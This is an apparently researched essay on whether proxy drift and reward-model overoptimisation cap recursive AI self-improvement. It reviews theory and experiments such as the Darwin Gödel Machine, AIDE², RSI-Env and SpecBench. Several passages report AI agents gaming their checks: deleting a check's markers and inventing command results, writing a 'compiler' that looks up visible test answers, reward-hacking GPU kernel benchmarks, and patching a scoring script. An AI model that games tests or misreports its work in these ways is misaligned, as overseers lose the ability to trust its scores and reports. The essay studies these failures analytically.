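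Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help if scores are heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost exactly as before but very rarely produce an output with an enormous score. If the chance of such an output falls in proportion to the rise in its score, its contribution to the average score stays the same, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The average score can therefore be arbitrarily high in a model that is no more useful than the original.

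### How far the assumptions hold

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments, and the larger one also scored 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked close to normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

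Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found would have been a poor exploit, because a model that used it 1% of the time would have moved a long way from its original behaviour (a divergence of about 13) for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward. This is limited evidence of light tails, since a stronger search might have found better exploits, and they inferred the tails of the errors from the measured tails of the scores.

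If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent. The features that let an answer exploit a flaw in the reward model may also make it a bad answer.

Dependence can put a ceiling on what selection achieves even when the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The test measures the best and worst candidates exactly, but when it scores a candidate whose true value lies between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. The errors spread more widely than the true values do, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates that got lucky. As the threshold rises,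 the average true value of the survivors levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a candidate worth 1 needs less luck than one worth 0 to reach a very high score, so the survivors cluster near 1.)

A self-improvement loop may easily violate the independence assumption, because the same system often produces both the change and the means of gaming the test. The result that half of every gain is real is therefore a useful baseline but not a reliable prediction.

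### The rise-and-fall curve and later work

Gao and colleagues found their curve before this theory existed, by fitting formulas to data. For reinforcement learning, the curve has a different form from the one for picking the best of many answers:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are again constants that depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to extremal failures, where optimisation takes the answers outside the range in which the proxy was accurate.

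Researchers chose the corresponding formula for picking the best answer after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. So in at least one setting, results from moderate optimisation were enough to predict the effects of much harder optimisation. The prediction required access to the true score, which in this experiment came from another model.

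They also worked out what refreshing the proxy should do. Suppose that the operators train a new reward model $k$ times, at equal intervals along the distance $d$, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time. The total gain becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

If the loop always travels the same distance $\ell$ between refreshes, then $d = k\ell$ and the formula reduces to $k\ell(\alpha - \beta \log \ell)$. The gain then grows in proportion to the number of refreshes, as long as $\ell$ is short enough for each stage to be worthwhile. Drift is a tax here rather than a cap only because the formula assumes that every new reward model is as good a guide as the last. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gains tapered off after about three refreshes, which suggests that this assumption may be optimistic.

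*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements stood in for true quality. Models often exploit the preference for long answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. A company therefore can't avoid drift just by dropping the explicit score, because the preference data still act as a proxy.

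Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of human feedback to the analysis. In their model, the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the training data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the real gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

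where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the original model and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

The bound depends on the amount of data because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data carry no information about any others. The model can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. No method of training the proxy can avoid this limit. Noise in the comparisons can reduce the gain that a limited amount of data supports, but it does not change the form of the law.

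Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of the human judge, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons covering 1,000 questions. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

For a fixed set of data, then, the real gain has a ceiling, however hard the loop optimises. New comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the bound is about 3.9 standard deviations, and doubling it to 7.8 would take about eight trillion. This is a tax by definition, since more comparisons always raise the ceiling, but collecting that many would be impossible.

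A loop can get around this ceiling. The proof assumes that the answers to compare are chosen without information about their quality, and it measures the gain from one starting model. If the operators improve the model and then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers, they start again from a higher average. The ceiling then applies to each stage separately. The total depends on whether later stages gain as much as earlier ones, which the theorem does not establish.

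### A model in which alignment decays

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* addresses the whole loop instead of one round of selection. The model treats each update as a small step of size $\eta$ and compares its direction with the one that would raise true capability fastest. The alignment coefficient $\rho$, at most 1, measures how much of the step is useful, and the rest is noise from generating and judging answers. A step improves the system on average if

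$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right).$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the capability landscape curves, and the two SNR terms are the signal-to-noise ratios of generation and judging. Noisier judging makes the condition harder to meet, and smaller steps make it easier.

Drift enters through one further assumption, that $\rho$ falls in proportion to the distance the system's parameters have travelled:

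$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} \approx -\gamma \left\lVert \frac{d\theta}{dt} \right\rVert,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\gamma$ for the rate of decay. If $\gamma$ is constant, $\rho$ declines in a straight line and reaches zero after a finite distance. Long before that, it may become too small to outweigh the noise. Taking smaller steps would lower the required level of alignment, but it wouldn't slow the decay per unit of distance, so it can't keep the loop going indefinitely. Refreshing the judge, for example with new human data or a stronger teacher, resets $\rho$ to a value closer to 1.

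The model is a clear way to state the disagreement, but it doesn't help to resolve it because its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. The paper describes the decay as heuristic, and neither derives it nor estimates $\gamma$ from data. The assumed linear decay stalls the loop if there are no refreshes, but the loop can continue for as long as someone supplies refreshes that restore nearly all of $\rho$.

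The inequality is also only a sufficient condition for improvement, so a loop that fails to meet it may still be improving. Its derivation assumes that systematic bias is negligible, but bias is the harder problem in practice. The paper shows that averaging the verdicts of several judges with independent errors divides the variance of the judging noise by the number of judges. However, judges built from similar models may share mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

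### Is harmful drift the default?

Maier and colleagues make the strongest general claim. They argue that a "strong Goodhart" regime, in which further optimisation of the proxy worsens performance on the true goal, is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Because nobody can tell in advance where this decline begins, they call for a limit on how hard developers optimise such systems.

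Maier and colleagues rely on recent papers by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which compare the tail of the true goal's distribution with the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case achievement of the true goal falls without limit. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these results are proven only for particular families of distributions.

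They argue that the discrepancy is unlikely by default to have the thinner tail, because human intentions are complex and a proxy leaves many aspects of them unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of these. This argument needs a further step, because the number of ways to be wrong does not determine how common very large errors are. Many small, independent errors tend to add up to something close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. The few existing measurements, by Kwa and colleagues, also suggest light tails, although the dependence between error and quality could still produce a decline.

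Gains on the true goal may have a heavy tail too. If a few changes to an AI system bring most of the progress, very high scores are more likely to reflect real breakthroughs. Neither side has measured this for AI research.

The argument is also weaker when the target is capability. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can fully write down the goal, which includes everything a developer wants from a system, such as truthfulness and fairness. Some parts of capability are much easier to specify, such as a program's running time or the validity of a formal proof. They leave less room for a discrepancy between the test and the goal, although a test can still have bugs. The wider ability to do tasks that nobody has written down is closer to the goal Maier and colleagues describe.

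Maier and colleagues are probably right that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, but a loop's operators don't always need to. They can check a held-out test regularly and return to an earlier version when the score starts to fall. This fails if the test doesn't measure what is declining, or if the decline can't be reversed. Irreversible decline matters most for Maier and colleagues' main concern, a system that resists correction. On the narrower question of whether capability would stall, their argument shows that harmful drift is possible but not that it is likely.

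### Which assumptions operators can check

The mathematics leaves the choice between cap and tax to facts about the particular loop. Operators can measure some of these fairly directly.

| Assumption | Effect on true capability | How operators could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The test has a time limit but never rewards a failure | Temporary loss on the listed tasks | Run the same tests with a longer limit |
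| Errors are normal and independent of quality | Constant tax | Compare scores with held-out results at several levels |
| Errors are independent, with a heavier tail than true quality | Cap on the gain from harder selection | Examine the very highest scorers |
| Errors are larger or more harmful in certain kinds of candidate | Anything from a mild tax to a decline | Look for features that high-scoring failures share |
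| The proxy learns from a fixed set of comparisons | Cap, which more data raise slowly | Plot real gains against the amount of data |
| Each refresh restores the same alignment | Tax | Measure the transfer fraction after every refresh |
| Each refresh restores a fixed share less than the last | Cap | Measure the transfer fraction after every refresh |

For selection within a round, one check covers several rows. The operators can take candidates at different score levels, judge them by a method the loop has never used, and see whether true quality is still rising at the highest scores. They don't need to know how the errors are distributed or whether they are independent. The check adds little work, because the loop has already generated and scored the candidates, and only a small sample needs to be judged again. In the heavy-tailed example above, checking about a hundred candidates that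 scored near 3 and a hundred that scored near 10 would probably reveal the problem.

The refresh rows are harder to check. If each refresh restores less than the last, the decline may take many rounds to show, and a slow approach to a ceiling looks much like slow growth without one. Operators also can't sample tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so the check can't detect errors on those. There could therefore be a cap that no available test would reveal, but that possibility isn't evidence that one exists.

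## What happened to real capability in the self-improving systems built so far?

Researchers have built several self-improvement loops and tested the results on tasks not used to select changes. When a loop used a test score to decide which changes to keep, ability on these other tasks mostly rose too, although often by less than the score and sometimes by almost nothing. Some abilities improved and others got worse in loops that accepted any change that ran. The longest run lasted 150 rounds, and most runs produced ten accepted changes or fewer, so we can't tell from these runs whether the gains would eventually stop.

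### Better code around the same model

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the program around its language model. Its gain on SWE-bench was measured on the same tasks used to select the winning agent, so luck may account for part of it. Polyglot allows a rough estimate of how much, because Zhang and colleagues also tested the original agent and the winner on the full benchmark. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the fifty tasks used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points instead of 24, a transfer fraction of about 0.7. The full benchmark includes the fifty selection tasks, so the fraction on tasks not used for selection was probably lower.

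Many of the changes look useful for any coding agent. The original agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Later versions could replace a single passage, and they also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. If these changes are as general as they look, they should still help with a different language model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the winners from both benchmarks.

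| Benchmark | Language model in the agent | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

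Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, especially the jump with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is larger than the gain in the run itself. The Polyglot results barely support it, because a gain of about one point is hard to distinguish from no gain. With the original code, the Claude models were already much better at Polyglot than o3-mini, so the evolved code may mainly have fixed weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

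Transfer between programming languages was better. An agent evolved mainly on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them, and far better than the original agent.

Following the score too closely led to a lower final score. The system reached 39.7% on SWE-bench when it always built on its top-scoring agent, and 50.0% when it sometimes built on weaker ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. A loop that keeps some low scorers therefore depends less on its proxy being right every time.

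The agent that deleted its check's markers and kept inventing command results came from a separate run of 150 rounds. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents gamed the check more often when the code was visible. They also scored each agent on only three tasks. In the main coding runs, the model that suggested improvements could read the benchmark's private tests, which would have made cheating easy. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' changes, however, and found no answers written into the code.

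### Eight days of unattended rewriting

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, had a better-protected score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set it to rewrite the code of a research agent, a program that repeatedly edits existing software to raise a chosen metric. The agent's tasks were training machine learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the prompts and feedback loops of other AI agents. Each task had a fixed dollar budget, so an agent could not raise its score by spending more.

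The agent saw a public score while it worked. The gate accepted a rewrite only if its average private score, calculated on data the agent never saw, beat the best so far. In eight days the loop proposed 99 rewrites and the gate accepted seven, which raised the average from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the gate accepted two and four rewrites.

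Across the three runs, about a quarter of the working rewrites that the gate rejected on the private score had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a gate that used the public score would have accepted them. Some may have been real improvements that the private score missed because of noise, but the proportion suggests how often a loop with a less protected test would wrongly accept rewrites.

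Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions of the agent on four benchmarks that had never influenced the run. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research code. In their adapted version of WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the selection tasks.

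| Held-out benchmark | Original agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (average percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The loop accepted five rewrites by step 47, and together they improved results on all four benchmarks. It accepted two more by step 85, each with a higher private score than the last, but only ALE-Bench shows a clear further gain. The other three results stayed the same within the margin of error. A falling transfer fraction would produce this pattern, but so would two small improvements on benchmarks that had little room left for gains. On WeatherBench 2, both evolved versions had already arrived at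 much the same solution. Two rewrites are too few to decide between these explanations.

The comparison with the human-engineered agent is only weak evidence that the loop can outdo two years of human engineering. On ALE-Bench, the human-engineered agent scored no better than the stripped-down program the loop started from, so those two years had added nothing measurable there for the loop to beat. The loop's agent and the human-engineered agent were level on FML-Bench. The loop's agent had a large lead on WeatherBench 2, but that result rests on three attempts at a single task, and the human-engineered agent's results varied widely between attempts.

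Some of the gain came from shorter prompts. The original agent put its entire history into most of its prompts, which kept growing until some runs crashed. The evolved agent used short summaries instead, and on two benchmarks its prompts ended up about fifty times smaller, which left room in a fixed budget for more attempts. Ordinary engineering improvements like these should carry over, and on ALE-Bench they did carry over to two stronger language models. With the evolved code, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash outscored Claude Fable 5 running the original code on the same budget. On MLE-Bench, however, the evolved code made no measurable difference to Fable 5.

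One change altered the scoring. A task's private scoring script had a fault that made every test fail if a single one did, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken test instead of exploiting it. Still, such a patch can raise an agent's score without making it better at research, and it shows that the code under selection could affect how the gate scored it. The patch can't explain the held-out results, which came from other benchmarks.

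### A fall in reward hacking

Nothing in the AIDE² loop measured reward hacking, so Srikanth and colleagues tested for it afterwards on a kind of task the loop had not used. The agents had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip, and could see how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a result as reward hacking if a kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup.

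The original agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The human-engineered agent also did it in 39%, about three more cases than the final version. The definition doesn't require intent to cheat, so it can include a kernel that looked fast by itself for innocent reasons. That makes the rate a fairly direct measure of proxy drift, and by this measure, drift in the agents' own work declined as the loop went on.

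Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites were responsible. Every coding prompt the final agent sends to its language model includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score, which may have helped. The gate probably helped too, because an agent that overfitted to the public score would tend to do badly on the private one. If so, selection worked against gaming here, whereas it rewarded gaming in the run that Zhang and colleagues scored with deletable markers. A loop's tendency to game its tests may therefore depend less on how long it runs than on whether its gate can distinguish gaming from real improvement.

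### Loops that accept any change that runs

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, gave their system more freedom by letting it retrain its language model as well as rewrite the program around it. It began with Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and a very simple program with two tools. Each run had up to ten three-hour rounds. In the runs labelled Self, each accepted version carried out the next round of improvement.

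The gate checked only that a new version worked. Qu and colleagues measured capability separately and did not use the results to decide whether to accept a change. In three of the Self runs, the system could request its score on a named benchmark, but it was not required to keep the highest-scoring version.

Each of these three runs had a different target. The run targeting Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts from 12.4% to 18.0%. The run targeting AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 60.0%. In the run targeting SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 65.6%.

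SimpleQA was the proxy in that run, so the fall in its score shows a lack of ability rather than proxy drift. The system failed to raise the score it was aiming at, which gives no evidence about whether a rising score would have reflected real gains. An ordinary gate would have prevented the loss by keeping the original version.

The two successes are also weaker evidence than they look. The gain on Terminal-Bench is five of 89 tasks, and the gain on AIME is two of 30 problems. A run that targeted general command-line skills and received no benchmark scores reached 70.0% on AIME, ten points more than the run that targeted AIME. Since runs can differ that much, the rise to 60.0% may have had little to do with the feedback.

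Four other Self runs received no benchmark scores while they were underway. One had no set direction, and the others aimed at reasoning, knowledge, or agentic skills (completing tasks with tools). In every case, Qu and colleagues told the system to preserve its other abilities, then tested the final version on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Goal of the run | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
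|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| No set direction | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Agentic skills | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

The knowledge run shows why one benchmark is not enough to judge overall capability. SimpleQA accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.0% after a change to the program, then to 88.0% after the updated system wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them. Over the same run, the system's score fell by 12 points on GPQA Diamond and by more than half on Terminal-Bench, but rose by 13 points on AIME. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the unweighted average of the four benchmarks rose only from 53.2% to 53.3%.

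This is closer to drift than the SimpleQA failure is, although the system never saw the SimpleQA score and so could not have been optimising it. The system relied on its own tests, and nobody can calculate a transfer fraction for the run without knowing each version's scores on them.

### What passing the visible tests leaves out

Loops that write software usually evaluate it with automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco AI, measured how much such tests can miss. It gave coding agents thirty tasks, from a simple file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it could combine tables, group rows and filter results,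 while a hidden test would require all three in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

Almost every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but often much lower on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, whichever of three search methods guided it. Among programs under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The larger gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line program that was supposed to be a compiler but instead looked up the answers to the visible tests.

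Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too broad. Making features work together is harder than making each one work alone, so a weak programmer would show a gap without trying to game the tests. Their results fit this explanation, since weaker models matched stronger ones on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The cause makes no difference to a gate, because the score is high either way, but it does affect what happens as models improve. A gap that comes from lack of skill should shrink, and this one was smaller for stronger models, although it never disappeared.

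More searching didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap over successive attempts and found that it widened in several settings, especially among the worst cases. When a program already passed nearly all the visible tests, a wider gap meant its hidden score had fallen. Keeping the highest-scoring program so far held the typical gap steadier over time, but with OpenAI's Codex agent this method produced the largest average gap of the three methods.

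These agents were writing ordinary software, not improving themselves, but the findings suggest two problems for a self-improvement loop. Once every candidate passes the visible tests, the gate can no longer separate good changes from bad ones, so the loop stops making progress unless someone supplies harder tests. And if larger changes to an AI system behave like larger programs, tests of separate features will become less reliable as the changes grow.

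### When the system judges itself

The four RSI-Env runs without benchmark scores show how well current agents judge their own changes, because the improver had to write its own tests. Qu and colleagues repeated these runs with two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improving the Qwen system from outside. Across all twelve runs, the improvers' tests evidently missed a lot. Terminal-Bench scores fell in ten of them, even though in every run the improver had instructions to avoid such losses. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the improver, the system accepted eight to ten changes in each run, and its GPQA Diamond score fell every time, by 4.6 to 10.7 points.

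A smaller example comes from AIDE², where one rejected rewrite had a language model compare possible solutions in pairs and pick the winners. The rewrite's private score was 0.090 below that of the current best agent, the largest drop among the ten kinds of rejected change that Srikanth and colleagues list. Poor judgement may not be the only reason, because each comparison also spent money that could have paid for another attempt.

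In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had an eight-billion-parameter model revise its own answers for up to twenty cycles on 189 tasks. Average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in coding and from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 on questions that test truthfulness. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules came from the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications. It makes sense that self-revision works better where answers are easy to check, as they usually are in coding and mathematics.

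The paper is weak evidence, though. It gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Its drift index measures how far the answers changed in meaning, wording and format, not the gap between a score and real ability. The system also revised only its answers, so working on one task didn't make it better at the next.

The self-grading models that Sun and colleagues trained eventually levelled off, but the improvers in RSI-Env kept making changes after their judgement had stopped being a useful guide. Self-judgement can therefore fail by stalling a loop or by letting it continue without useful guidance, and only an outside test can detect the second failure.

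### Whether better agents became better improvers

An intelligence explosion would also require the improved system to be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the original agent write every change throughout a run, so that improvements never fed back into the process. The best agent from that run scored 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot selection tasks, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system. Progress in that run also slowed early, and 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

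This supports the assumption that a better coding score means a better self-improver, at least over 80 rounds. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the ten-point difference is unlikely to be luck. However, this is an unusually favourable case, because improving a coding agent's code is itself a coding task.

The corresponding test of AIDE² was inconclusive. During the eight-day run, the human-engineered agent had done all the rewriting, using Claude Opus 4.7. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the loop again from the version reached at step 47. That evolved version did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-engineered agent did it in three others. After fifty steps, the average score was 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The evolved agent reached its final level in about twenty steps and the human-engineered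 agent in about forty, but three runs of each were too few to establish a difference.

RSI-Env has no test of this kind. In the knowledge run, the updated system produced a second improvement, but Qu and colleagues did not have the original system attempt the same step, so the first improvement may not have contributed to the second. Their comparison with stronger models acting as outside engineers is also hard to interpret. On the main benchmark for each of the reasoning, knowledge and agentic goals, the small Qwen system did better after working on itself than after either stronger model worked on it. But GPT-5.6 Sol used little more than one of its thirty hours in each of these runs, while the Qwen system used at least 24.

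### How far the runs reach

To test whether drift caps self-improvement, researchers would need long runs with several held-out measurements along the way to see whether the transfer fraction was falling and how fast. Existing runs provide very little of this data.

| Loop | Rounds | Accepted changes | When researchers measured held-out ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding | 80 | About 40 working agents on SWE-bench | Start and end |
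| Darwin Gödel Machine, invented results | 150 | Not reported | Never (they inspected the code) |
| AIDE², longest run | 99 | 7 | Start, step 47 and step 85 |
| RSI-Env, without benchmark scores | Up to 10 | 1 to 10 per run | Start and end, with one extra SimpleQA score in the knowledge run |

Qu and colleagues describe other recent test environments that are shorter still. One, RSI-Forge, runs three sessions and never changes the underlying model. Each session inherits the code and notes of the one before.

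Runs this short could not distinguish a cap from a tax, even with perfect measurements. In the earlier invented example, the loop that hits a ceiling and the loop whose transfer fraction levels off at 0.3 differ by 1% after seven rounds. AIDE² accepted seven changes, and the margins of error on its held-out results are often larger than that 1% difference.

The runs rule out the extreme sceptical view that optimising a benchmark yields no real gains from the start. But none of the loops that selected by score changed its tests during the run, so they don't show whether updating a proxy that no longer tracks real capability would keep progress going. These loops also didn't retrain their language models, which may produce larger gains and worse drift.

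Longer experiments would be expensive, since a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Srikanth and colleagues say they would have needed extra runs and held-out tests to settle whether their evolved agent was better at making improvements, and that these would have been prohibitively expensive.

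## Have benchmark gains carried over to new tests and real work?

Machine learning researchers have run a slower version of the self-improvement loop by hand for years, using shared benchmarks as the proxy. Several groups have written new tests to check whether the benchmark gains carry over, or have looked for those gains in ordinary work.

Most of the gains carried over to new tests of the same kind, but AI systems achieve much less in real work than their scores suggest. None of these studies gives good evidence that this shortfall grows in the way it would have to if proxy drift capped recursive self-improvement.

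### Gaps in level and gaps in slope

A gap in level is the difference between a system's score and its real ability at one moment. The slope, or transfer fraction, is how much real ability improves for each unit of improvement in the score. A hypothetical example on a scale with no maximum shows why the distinction matters.

| Score | Real ability, constant gap | Real ability, constant slope of 0.6 | Real ability, slope halves each time |
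|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| 30 | 24 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 34 | 24 | 11.25 |

With a constant gap, the score is always 6 units too high, but real ability rises as much as the score does. With a constant slope of 0.6, real ability rises by only 0.6 units for each unit of score, so the gap widens forever, but this slows real progress without capping it. Real ability approaches a ceiling, 12 in this example, only if the slope keeps shrinking quickly enough.

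A widening gap is therefore weaker evidence for a cap than it looks. One comparison between benchmark scores and real performance gives only the size of the gap. Two comparisons give the average rate at which it widened, and researchers need at least three to see whether that rate is changing.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models on the same images they used to report results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test to find out how much of the progress was real. They collected 10,000 new photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the original source, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under instructions that closely matched the original ones. They also rebuilt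 CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images.

Accuracy on the new tests was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The top-scoring ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. When a correct label anywhere in a model's top five guesses counted as a success, the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models ranked in almost the same order as before, and each additional point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

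Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost more, because more tuning had gone into them. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they picked the candidate images that crowd workers had most consistently matched to the label, average accuracy was 2 points above the original instead of 12 below.

The slopes above 1 overstate how well gains carried over, because a point is harder to gain near the top of a test. Between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the top-scoring model, errors fell by 61% on the old test and by 50% on the new one. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the transfer fraction is about 0.75. The slope held steady on this scale too, with about the same fraction from AlexNet to VGG-19, a mid-ranking model, as from VGG-19 to the top-scoring model. Drift could therefore have been a tax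 here, but it showed no sign of becoming a cap.

The experiment could not rule out every kind of overfitting, because tuning might have caused all models to lose the same number of points on the new test, which would leave the slope unchanged. Recht and colleagues also cite work by Kornblith and others, who found that models with higher ImageNet scores usually did better on other image collections after some retraining, and that the relationship was roughly linear. This suggests the gains were fairly general, although those collections were not new tests.

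### Thousands of submissions to one leaderboard

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, keeps the kind of held-out test that Recht and colleagues had to build by hand. It randomly splits the test examples into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but Kaggle chooses the winner using only the private scores, which it reveals at the end.

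Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If competitors had mostly been fitting the public examples, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. The two rose together in 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, and in the exception the organisers had not divided the examples randomly. In most of the 34, the average difference between the two scores was within 2 points in either direction, as chance would produce. The five competitions with larger differences had tiny test sets or a faulty split.

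The highest scorers showed slightly more drift. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, which received 24,532 submissions, public scores among the top tenth overstated private scores by about one point. Roelofs and colleagues also found that gaps too large to be chance were more common among top submissions than among teams' first attempts. So there was some adaptation to the public test, but it was small. The researchers suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

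*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception, a contest to pick out traces of the Higgs boson in particle physics data that drew close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking finished eighth in the private one. It had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score, and its results show a sharp peak on the public examples but not on the private ones. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions, ranks them against private scores because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. These cases are consistent with overfitting being possible but uncommon when many people compete on a large test.

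### School mathematics without the leaked answers

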